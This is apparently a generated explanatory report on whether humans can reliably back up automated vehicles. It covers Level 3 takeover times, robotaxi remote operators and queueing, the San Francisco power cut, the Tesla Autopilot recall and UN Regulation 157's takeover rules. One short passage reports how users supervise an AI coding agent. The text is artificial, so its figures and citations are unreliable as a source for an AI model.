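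In a Level 3 takeover, the driver has only seconds to respond, as a pilot does, but may first have to make sense of an unfamiliar situation, as a plant operator does. None of the four frameworks has a risk-reduction credit suited to this combination.

The car in the earlier example could have at most one failed takeover in 100,000. If car makers credited drivers with the same factor of ten that chemical plants credit to their operators, even though drivers don't have minutes to respond, other safeguards would still have to supply the remaining factor of 10,000.

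## Can one remote operator back up many vehicles?

A robotaxi often has no one aboard who could drive it. A Level 4 car must reach a safe stop by itself, so in principle it can be proven safe without human backup. Companies that run these cars still keep people in control rooms to help when a car cannot determine how to proceed. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of these companies what their remote staff do, and their replies describe three jobs.

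### Advising, authorising and driving

A remote operator's first job is to advise. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, limits its remote specialists to giving information, for example about an unusual road closure. The lorry follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, and Zoox describe their systems similarly.

A remote operator can also authorise a manoeuvre. When a Motional car meets something ambiguous, it typically stops, calls the control room and proposes a plan, which the operator approves or replaces. May Mobility's staff likewise authorise choices outside the car's pre-approved behaviour. At both companies, the software can still reject the plan.

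Driving the car directly is the rarest of the three jobs. Tesla lets its operators do so as a last resort, to move a car out of an awkward position. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. Waymo's operators can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 nobody had used this tool outside training.

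| Job | If the operator is slow | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | The car keeps driving, or waits if it cannot resolve the question itself | The car settles the question alone or pulls over |
| Authorising | The car stands still and waits | The car stays where it is until someone comes to fetch it |
| Driving | The car moves on commands based on an old picture of the road | The car has to stop by itself |

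In the first two rows, a late answer from the remote operator does not cause a collision as long as the car can keep itself safe in the meantime. The car is its own backup controller, and the operator's job is to get it moving again. Safety depends on the operator's response time only when the operator drives the car directly, as it would with a driver in the seat.

A wrong answer from a remote operator can still be dangerous. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. All seven companies had told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but a safety proof that treats advice as harmless needs evidence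 that the car can recognise bad advice, even about the thing it was unsure of.

### Why a distant operator is slow

Network latency is the delay as camera images travel from the car to the control room and replies travel back. Companies gave Markey's office one-way figures ranging from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Motional's is 300 from the car to the operator and 80 in the other direction.

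With a round-trip delay of 380 milliseconds, a remote driver would see the effect of each steering movement more than a third of a second late. A car covers 1.7 metres in that time at 10 mph, and almost 14 metres at 130 km/h. Markey's office cites a 2019 study suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and adds that nobody has established a corresponding limit for remote advice. Some delays are also much longer than the average. May Mobility's worst case is 500 milliseconds, at least three and a half times its usual delay. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

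The operator usually takes much longer to respond than the network takes to carry the messages. Waymo says the average time from a car's request to the answer is "a matter of seconds", of which even the overseas connection accounts for about half a second. Its agents wait in a common pool and answer one request after another instead of following particular cars, so they have probably not been watching the street where a car needs help. A driver who looks up from a book at least knows which road the car is on and roughly how heavy the traffic was. Companies try to shorten the operator's response time by showing what the car sees and what it plans to do.

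A remote driver also lacks some of the information that a driver in the seat has. Video does not convey how hard the car is braking or how well the tyres grip, and a flat screen does not give each eye the slightly different view that helps people judge short distances. These losses matter little when an operator is approving a route around a parked van but a great deal when steering past it, which is a good reason to limit direct control to walking or cycling speeds.

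### Fan-out

Running a control room is economical only if each operator can look after many cars. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to estimate the number, which they call fan-out. It depends on how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, the neglect time, and on how long a person needs to deal with it, the interaction time:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

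If a car drives for 29.5 minutes and then needs an operator for 30 seconds, the fan-out is 30 / 0.5, so one operator could cover 60 cars. If someone drives the car remotely, its neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is close to one. Olsen and Goodrich warn that neglect time and intervention time affect each other. An operator with more robots has more to remember about each, so every intervention takes longer. They also point out that a robot can gain neglect time by moving more slowly, since it takes longer to reach the next problem.

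The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that machines ask for help one after another and that the operator responds at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

With an average wait of 30 seconds, the fan-out in the example falls from 60 cars to about 30.

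In this model, a machine waits while the operator deals with another machine or until the operator notices that it needs help, which can take from seconds to minutes. Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with a simulation in which one person supervised four drones on a military mission. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of what was going on. Capacity fell by 36% even when the drones were so automated that the operator only handled exceptions.

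A robotaxi that calls for help avoids much of the second kind of waiting, because software passes the call to a free operator. This works only for problems the car detects. Nobody at Waymo watches the cars for problems their software misses, and because people are bad at noticing rare failures, watching 40 cars might not help much.

The estimate also depends on how long people are willing to leave a machine alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage by itself from how long the person believes it can. The first determines the maximum number of robots one person can supervise, but someone who checks on them too early will supervise fewer.

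People who supervise AI software agents change how they do it as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic found that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to approve fewer actions in advance and instead step in when something looks wrong. The interruption rate does not show how many mistakes they missed.

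### When requests arrive together

A company can shorten waits by pooling its operators, so that any free one takes the next call. Suppose that ten operators look after 400 cars and each request occupies an operator for 30 seconds on average. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute. If cars ask at random moments, independently of one another, and the length of the calls varies randomly around the average (exponentially, in the standard model), queueing theory gives the average wait before an operator picks up:

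wait = C × 30 seconds / (10 − a).

Here a is the average number of busy operators, and C, given by the standard Erlang C formula, is the chance that all ten are busy when a request arrives.

| Each car asks once every | Share of operators busy | Chance of having to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 67% | 17% | 1.6 s |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 41% | 6 s |
| 22 minutes | 91% | 70% | 23 s |
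| 21 minutes | 95% | 83% | 53 s |

With requests every 30 minutes, the service looks excellent. Pooling makes a large difference, because if each operator instead had 40 cars of their own and could not help a colleague, the average wait at the same workload would be a minute. But from the first row to the last, requests rise by only 43% while the wait becomes more than 30 times as long. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which people performed markedly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, so in the lower rows each call would probably take longer than 30 seconds.

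Now suppose the traffic lights fail across the city and 200 of the 400 cars ask for help at once. The operators can handle ten requests at a time. The last cars wait nine and a half minutes for an operator, and the average wait is nearly five minutes, about 180 times as long as on a normal day.

It gets worse if the cause persists. Suppose every car reaches a dark junction after every five minutes of driving and asks for confirmation. The operators can still answer only 20 requests a minute, so each of the 400 cars gets an answer once every 20 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and stands still for the other fifteen, so about 300 cars are blocking a street at any moment. To answer promptly and keep its operators less than 70% busy, the company would need about 52 of them instead of ten.

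The table assumes that cars need help independently of one another. A power cut, a flood or a faulty software update breaks this assumption by giving every car the same problem at the same time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a junction with a dark traffic light as one where everyone must stop and take turns, and they sometimes also ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars passed through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

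According to a later filing by Waymo (2026) with California's transport regulator, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and operators took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions until an operator replied. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. The total includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates how often a car was waiting at a dark signal for an operator. Waymo did not publish how long the stops lasted.

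Waymo describes its remote staff as advisers, but a car that waits at a junction until one of them replies needs their authorisation to proceed. Whether a company's operators are advisers in practice depends on what its cars do before they get a reply.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because cars already on the street still had to return to base. A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Waymo told the regulator that it knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, but the city's records show at least four. The city cautions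 that its staff were too busy to record everything, and that it is hard to separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

Emergency dispatchers trying to report stuck cars called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests that left cars stuck waiting for remote operators had also delayed the hotline.

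Mobile network failures may also have contributed to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out mobile networks, but Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog. Koopman, the safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The queueing example supports this reading. Asking for confirmation at a dark junction is cautious for a single car, and Waymo says the rule worked in smaller outages, but it became a problem when hundreds of cars applied it on the same evening.

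Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. Reducing requests should help much more than adding a few operators. But this fix is specific to power cuts, and after an earthquake the cars would need help with other problems. It also removes a human check at some junctions, so the software has to handle those correctly on its own.

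### What companies disclosed in 2026

Waymo gave the most detailed figures. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. According to its letter to Markey, about half of the agents are in the Philippines and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan, and a US team handles collisions and other emergencies. If one centre fails, the others take over its work, which protects against losing staff but not against a surge in demand.

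The other companies disclosed less about numbers. Tesla's operators work in Austin and Palo Alto, Aurora's in Texas and Pittsburgh, Motional's in Las Vegas and May Mobility's in Ann Arbor. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

None of the seven companies told the senator how often its cars ask for help, so outsiders can't calculate how busy the operators are. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles an hour for each agent on duty. If each request took 30 seconds, the agents could handle as many as one request every three miles. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the staffing figure whether the cars hardly ever need help or need it several times on a long trip. Waymo says the rate per mile has fallen and its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

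At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives did not think the number or location of its operators would be a problem in a future emergency. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood, quoted in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, asked how the company could justify relying on people in the Philippines to assess conditions in San Francisco. The extra tenth of a second of latency is a minor problem compared with how many requests arrive at once and how many agents are free to answer them.

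Zoox treats operator time as a limit on the size of its service. It monitors how busy its operators are and, when necessary, puts more staff on duty, moves calls to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. This works when demand builds up over about an hour. It works less well in a sudden citywide failure, because the cars that most need an answer are already on the road.

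## Can driver monitoring, better timing and training make people reliable enough?

One optimistic view is that drivers make poor backups because cars give them poor support. Long before the car asks the driver to take over, a camera could check whether they are awake. Software could alert slower drivers earlier, and owners could practise takeovers in advance. Many of the discouraging results so far come from cars and simulators that gave every driver the same few seconds to take over, whatever state they were in.

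Crash records suggest there is a lot to gain. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), studied crashes in which a Tesla hit something in its path while using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system. For 109 of these crashes, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

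| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 |
| Less than 2 s | 8 |

In the log-normal example used earlier, about 92% of drivers steer or brake within five seconds of a takeover request. An alert when the hazard came into view might have let the Tesla drivers avoid many of the 59 crashes in the first two rows, or at least crash at lower speed.

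### What a car can measure about its driver

The simplest monitor is a torque sensor in the steering column, which measures the small turning force of a hand on the wheel. It shows that a hand is there but not where the driver is looking. A camera aimed at the face can track where the head and eyes point and whether the eyes are closed, so it can detect a driver who is asleep or staring at a phone.

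Liang and colleagues' 2026 review compares the signals that software could use to predict how soon a driver will take over. The evidence is consistent for steering and pedal sensors, which show physical readiness. Gaze strongly predicts delay, but poor light or a blocked view can stop the camera from tracking it. The evidence is weakest for mental state, which is also the hardest to measure because heart-rate trackers and similar devices must be worn and pick up noise from movement.

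Monitoring drivers' eyes and hands leaves a serious gap, because it can miss drivers who are not ready to take over. In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments, reminders kept drivers watching the road with their hands on the wheel, but some still crashed, and a camera and a torque sensor would have passed them. In a simulator experiment with 57 drivers at Delft University of Technology, Liang and colleagues found that takeover time was best predicted by drivers' own ratings of how capable they felt of handling the task. These ratings, which a camera cannot record, explained more than any measure of where drivers looked.

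### Tesla's engagement checks

The largest body of field evidence on attention checks comes from NHTSA's investigations of Tesla. They began in August 2021, and NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) attributes them to a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 included 211 collisions with something in the car's path, 145 skids on slippery roads, and 111 crashes in which the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident. Thirteen of the 211 collisions were fatal, killing 14 people.

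In the 135 crashes for which the car had recorded the driver's actions, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement, so drivers could meet those criteria without being ready to act.

The 82% figure is drawn only from crashes, so it leaves out drivers who noticed a hazard and braked in time. It therefore does not measure how often Autopilot users miss hazards. NHTSA also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla's cars mostly report crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record.

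Tesla may also be a poor guide to what monitoring can do. Investigators compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier because it combined weak driver monitoring with few limits on where and how drivers could use the system. Stricter monitoring might work better, but the comparison does not show how much better.

In December 2023 Tesla issued a recall by software update and conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse." NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the update's five changes.

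| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers do not realise that the automatic steering is off | An optional setting in which steering by hand switches off speed control as well, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the motorway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after it starts |
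| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after repeated forced switch-offs |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists about 2.03 million cars and 20 crashes after the update, none with a recorded injury. Nine were collisions with something in the car's path. In its own tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in how the warnings began before and after the update. It also found that the setting in the first row was off by default in cars already on the road, and that a driver could change it while driving.

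The 20 crashes do not show whether the remedy worked. In the year to August 2023, investigators had counted 216 crashes of the same three kinds, or about 18 a month. The 20 occurred over roughly four and a half months, or about 4 a month. The drop could mean that the changes helped, but the later count was preliminary and covered only cars that had the update. The comparison also ignores how far the cars drove, and Tesla had separately released software to reduce skids.

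The regulator has since begun examining Full Self-Driving as well, a more capable Tesla system that the driver must also supervise. In March 2026 it moved that investigation to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further deadly crashes in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was recorded as switched on. A record that the system was on does not show whether the automation or the driver's inattention caused the crash, and redactions in the federal files make the cause harder for outsiders to determine.

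### Giving each driver the right amount of time

A Level 3 system can vary when it requests a takeover. Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes follow an inverted U, first improving and then declining as the driver's time budget for taking over grows. They expect the decline to be mostly in comfort and efficiency, with safety staying high beyond the peak, although a driver might mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

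The best time budget for a takeover varies widely across the experiments that Liang and colleagues review. One found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Another found that seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed budget suits everyone, so they want the car to predict how long each takeover will take and then add a buffer.

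Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, estimated that buffer from the Delft experiment. After every takeover, drivers said how many seconds more or less they would have liked. The median preferred buffer was 6.35 seconds for drivers who had responded quickly and 5.30 seconds for those who had taken longer. The proposed rule therefore adds 6.35 seconds when the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds when it is more.

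| Predicted takeover time | Buffer | Time budget | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 6.35 s | 8.35 s | 302 m |
| 3.0 s | 6.35 s | 9.35 s | 338 m |
| 3.1 s | 5.30 s | 8.40 s | 303 m |
| 5.0 s | 5.30 s | 10.30 s | 372 m |

Oddly, the rule gives a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.1 seconds almost a second less than one with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds. The researchers also fitted a straight line to the preferences (6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times the takeover time), which avoids this drop and would give both drivers about 8.7 seconds.

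In the experiment, drivers who had five or six seconds left when they began to act were the most satisfied and the least worried about crashing, and they braked more gently than those with less time. This doesn't establish how much buffer is enough, because everyone had the same seven-second budget and the drivers with the most time left were those who had responded within two seconds. Extra time may improve driving, or people who respond quickly may also drive better afterwards. To separate the two explanations, experimenters would have to vary the budget, and they would have to go beyond seven seconds to find out whether outcomes really get worse.

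Liang and colleagues found that their rule came closer than a fixed seven seconds to the budgets that drivers wanted, by 13% on the average error and 16% on a measure that penalises large errors. The comparison favours the rule, because the two buffers came from the same drivers' answers, and most of those drivers wanted more than seven seconds, so a longer fixed budget would probably have scored better too. None of the participants drove with an adaptive budget, and no takeover with the fixed budget ended in a crash, so the experiment could not have shown that the rule prevents crashes.

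The rule also requires predicting the takeover time. Liang and colleagues trained a model on 466 takeovers by the Delft drivers. Its predictions were off by 0.88 seconds on average, with a root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, of 1.12 seconds. Its inputs included ratings that drivers gave after the takeover, which a car would not have in time. When the model used only driver traits such as age, experience and driving style, the errors rose to 1.01 and 1.31 seconds.

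The researchers dropped 16 of the 513 takeovers before the analysis because the driver had either taken control before the request or forgotten to press the button that switched the car to manual. Excluding forgotten button presses is reasonable in a study of reaction times, but on the road they would be failed handovers.

An adaptive time budget requires the car to detect its limit early enough. The researchers intend the method for non-urgent situations. When another car suddenly cuts in, the automation has to alert the driver or act at once, and the time available depends on the traffic.

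### Warning twice and sharing the wheel

A staged warning uses two signals. The first is a cue to get ready and requires no action, and the second is the request to take over. In a 2025 experiment by Zhang and others, summarised by Liang and colleagues, drivers were most satisfied with seven seconds between the signals, which gave them time to understand the situation. With nine seconds, they turned more of their attention back to their other task, which made the first signal less useful.

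If the second signal comes seven seconds before the limit and the first comes seven seconds earlier, the car has to foresee the problem 14 seconds ahead, or about 500 metres at 130 km/h. It may not be able to do that for unmapped roadworks.

In shared steering, the driver and the automation act on the same wheel. The Level 2 systems that NHTSA compared with Autopilot worked roughly this way, suspending lane-keeping while the driver steered and resuming it automatically afterwards. Autopilot instead resisted the driver's steering, and its automatic steering switched off if the driver pushed harder. Investigators thought this could discourage drivers from steering at all.

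The system could also leave nobody steering. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, lane-keeping stopped but speed control stayed on, and some drivers apparently did not notice. The detailed part of the investigation, which covered crashes up to August 2022, found 55 of these cases. In 43 of them (78%), the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

These crashes point to a risk in gradual handover, in which the automation gives up control bit by bit. The driver has time to get a feel for the car, but may misjudge who is responsible for the next bend. Tesla instead lets owners choose a setting that switches off steering and speed control together, so that they realize from the sudden slowing that they are driving. A gradual system would need an equally obvious signal.

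### Practice

Practice makes drivers about a second faster by their second takeover. The Delft participants had a ten-minute practice drive before the measurements began, so they were not beginners even at their first recorded takeover. Instruction without practice seems to help much less, since the drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' study had been briefed.

How long the benefit lasts matters as much as its size. In the Delft experiment, each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, so drivers had hardly any time to forget. An owner who drives an hour a day in a car that makes one request per 100 hours would go more than three months between takeovers. Experiments with repeated requests in one session cannot show how much of the one-second gain lasts that long.

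Casner and colleagues found that the airline pilots they tested had kept their manual skills better than their ability to recognise a failure. If drivers are similar, practice will have a lasting effect on how quickly they find the wheel and pedals, and a weaker effect on how well they work out what has gone wrong. Pilots are only a rough guide, though, because they have years of training. A driver with one afternoon of practice may forget both skills.

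### Which measures reach the slowest drivers?

A safety proof depends on the slowest drivers, and the average response time can fall even if they get no faster. In the earlier example, 3.7% of drivers who respond take longer than six seconds, which leaves them less than four seconds of a ten-second budget for the manoeuvre. If practice cuts the average by about a second, the effect on late responses depends on which drivers get faster.

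| Who gets faster | New average | Drivers later than 6 s |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.7 s | 3.7% |
| Everyone but the slowest 5%, by about a second | 1.8 s | 3.7% |
| Nearly everyone, by a second | 1.7 s | 1.8% |
| Everyone, in the same proportion | 1.7 s | 0.4% |

The last three rows have almost the same average, but the share of late drivers differs by a factor of ten, which a study that reported only averages would miss. The last row may be achievable, since Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with shorter averages also tend to have a smaller spread. Even then, 0.4% is about 400 times the one failure in 100,000 that the earlier example allowed.

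Adaptive timing can help slow drivers only if the software identifies them in advance. The Delft rule gives drivers with a predicted takeover time above three seconds a buffer of 5.30 seconds, so less than four seconds remain if they take over more than 1.30 seconds later than predicted. If the prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.12 seconds, this happens in about 12% of their takeovers. It happens in about 2% of takeovers by drivers predicted to be quick, who get a longer buffer. The rule follows what drivers said they wanted, so it gives the smaller margin to the people more likely to need the extra time. A designer could reverse this, but takeover times are skewed towards slow responses, so the largest errors will probably be larger than a normal distribution suggests.

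A driver who is fast asleep and misses one warning will probably miss a second for the same reason. A second warning would help much more if the misses were independent. In that case, if one driver in 1,000 missed each warning, only one in a million would miss both.

Of all these measures, a camera is the most direct way to deal with drivers who would never respond. In the earlier example, one driver in 1,000 never took over, however long the car waited. To reduce that to one in 100,000, a camera would have to identify 99 of every 100 such drivers before the request. The drivers it missed would still account for all the failures allowed, leaving no room for drivers who respond too late. The camera would also miss a driver who is awake and looking at the road but does not understand that the car needs help. When the camera finds someone asleep, waking them takes time that the car may not have,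 so the car needs a way to reach safety without them.

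## What happens when the driver does not respond?

Some Level 3 drivers will be asleep, ill or slow to respond when the car asks them to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets out what the car must then do if it has an automated lane keeping system. These systems hold a car in its lane and control its speed for long periods without input from the driver. The United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation, including the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Australia, but not the United States or China. The rules described here took effect in January 2023, and the record lists further amendments up to January 2026.

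### Checking that someone is there

The car must check that a driver is present. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the seat belt, the car must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. The car must also check that the driver is awake and available by detecting signs such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements, or the use of a control that only the driver can reach. If fewer than two of these signs have confirmed the driver's availability in the last 30 seconds, the car gives a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

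Suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h just after the car has confirmed two signs. The table assumes that the car waits as long as it is allowed before making the request, keeps its speed during the request, and then stops as soon as the rules permit.

| Time since the last signs | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | Warns the driver | 1,080 m |
| 45 s | Issues a takeover request | 1,630 m |
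| 49 s | Makes the request more insistent | 1,770 m |
| 55 s | Begins to stop | 1,990 m |
| 64 s | Stands still | 2,150 m |

The car drives itself for those two kilometres, so the sleeping driver is a danger only if the automation cannot cope. That could happen if roadworks appear during the first 45 seconds, when the car may not yet have detected that the driver is asleep.

These checks show little more than that the driver is awake. A driver absorbed in a novel would pass because they still blink and move. The car checks for attention only when the driver starts to take over, and then it is enough for the driver to look mainly at the road, look at the mirrors, or turn their head towards the driving task. The drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiments who crashed while looking at the obstacle could have passed this check.

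### The request and the ten seconds

A takeover request must include a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. The car must also switch off any film or game on its built-in screens. That rule doesn't cover a phone or a book in the driver's hands, although handheld devices delay drivers more than fixed screens do.

The automation has to keep driving while it waits. It may slow down, but it may stop only if the situation requires it, for example because something blocks the lane. Within four seconds of the request, it must make the request more insistent and add a vibration or a jolt. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car must start a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request. In the log-normal example used earlier, about one in 370 responding drivers would still not have touched the controls by then.

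During the manoeuvre the car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s², though it may briefly brake harder to rouse the driver. It must try to stop wherever the risk is lowest, which may be on the hard shoulder or in its own lane. The driver can take over at any point before it stops. Afterwards the automation switches off, the hazard lights stay on, and the car does not move until someone drives it. The driver can't use the system again without restarting the engine.

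Under Regulation 157, drivers can end a takeover request by taking hold of the wheel, provided that the car confirms they are attentive. They can also end it by steering firmly, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The car may not then switch to a more limited mode that still steers or controls the speed, though it may withdraw some steering support gradually and must keep emergency braking available. The regulation thus rules out the partial switch-off that preceded some of the Tesla crashes.

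### A planned event: the end of the motorway stretch

A planned event is one known in advance, such as the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway. UNECE requires the car to request a takeover early enough to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during the ten-second wait and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². It must therefore make the request at least 524 metres before the exit, about 19 seconds before it would come to a stop.

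If the driver is asleep, the takeover request becomes more insistent with 380 metres to go, and the vehicle starts braking with 163 metres to go. A driver woken by the jolt still has several seconds to take over.

The hardest question is where the car should stop. The original version of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covered only passenger cars at up to 60 km/h. From that speed a car stops in 35 metres, and the surrounding traffic is probably slow too, so stopping in its lane is less dangerous than it would be in fast traffic. Amendments in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre.

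That lane change has rules of its own, and they depend on what a car coming up from behind can do. Normally the stopping car may not begin the change in the first three seconds. It must then aim to leave enough room that an approaching vehicle never has to brake harder than 3.7 m/s². Suppose the car has slowed to 80 km/h and wants to move into a slower lane, where another car is approaching at 130 km/h. If the other driver starts braking 0.4 seconds into the manoeuvre, the gap has to be at least

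(13.9 × 0.4) + 13.9² / (2 × 3.7) + (22.2 × 0.5) = 43 metres.

The first term is the distance the approaching vehicle gains before it brakes, the second is the distance it gains while braking, and the third is a half-second margin. The 0.4 seconds applies when the automated car's sensors have had a full view of that vehicle for at least a second. Otherwise the calculation normally allows 1.4 seconds, and the gap grows to about 57 metres.

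Even if the sensors detect nobody behind, the car must assume that a vehicle is in the lane at the very edge of sensor range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower. For the hard shoulder, it may assume a slower vehicle. Engineers can check this rule by calculation because it specifies the unseen vehicle's speed and how hard it will brake.

### An unplanned event: roadworks missing from the map

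UNECE's examples of unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The car doesn't know in advance where these will occur, so it has to ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem.

If a car travelling at 130 km/h detects cones blocking its lane 300 metres ahead, it will reach them in 8.3 seconds, before the ten-second wait is over. The minimum risk manoeuvre would therefore start too late. The automation must instead meet a separate requirement to be able to stop for a blocked lane from any speed at which it operates. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it has to start within 3.8 seconds of detecting the cones. About 18% of drivers in the log-normal example would not have responded by then.

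The next table shows how the car's duties change with the distance at which it detects the cones, assuming that it brakes at once.

| Cones detected at | Steady braking needed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 2.2 m/s² | Slows as part of normal driving while the request runs |
| 150 m | 4.3 m/s² | Brakes firmly, still as part of normal driving |
| 120 m | 5.4 m/s² | Performs an emergency manoeuvre |
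| 80 m | 8.2 m/s² | Brakes fully and, at 8 m/s², still hits the cones at about 18 km/h |

The car must perform an emergency manoeuvre when braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent a collision. It may then brake as hard as it can and may also swerve. It may leave its lane only if its sensors cover the front, sides and rear well enough and swerving is at least as safe as braking. Once the danger has passed, the automation continues driving.

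If the driver grabs the wheel during an emergency manoeuvre, the regulation allows the car to delay the handover until the risk of collision has gone. It also allows the car to weaken or ignore an input that would itself cause an imminent collision. The F-16's ground collision system is similar, although the pilot can override it.

The original version also required the sensors to detect other road users at least 46 metres ahead, a distance a car covers in 2.8 seconds at 60 km/h. If the automated system immediately brakes at 4 m/s², the car stops in 35 metres. A driver who takes 2.72 seconds to respond, the average found by Zhang and colleagues, would travel 45 metres before touching the controls, leaving too little distance to stop.

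Suppose instead that the roadworks shift the lane sideways without blocking it. The automation then has to keep driving for ten seconds, or 361 metres at full speed, possibly through the stretch that prompted the request. It therefore has to slow down and handle the roadworks itself, and the manufacturer has to convince the approval authority that it will.

### A machine as the last fallback

This contract differs from the one Li and colleagues formalized because the car can never rely on the driver being in control. If nobody takes over, the car keeps driving and then stops, so ignoring the request changes where the trip ends but should not cause a crash.

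The exception is what UNECE calls a severe failure, such as a loss of power, a brake failure or the breakdown of an essential control unit. The car may then begin its minimum risk manoeuvre immediately. UNECE accepts that the car may no longer meet the other requirements, but says it should aim to return control to the driver safely. In those cases a person may again be the only working backup. UNECE defines a severe failure of the automation as one that is very unlikely. A single faulty sensor doesn't count unless something else also makes the system unsafe.

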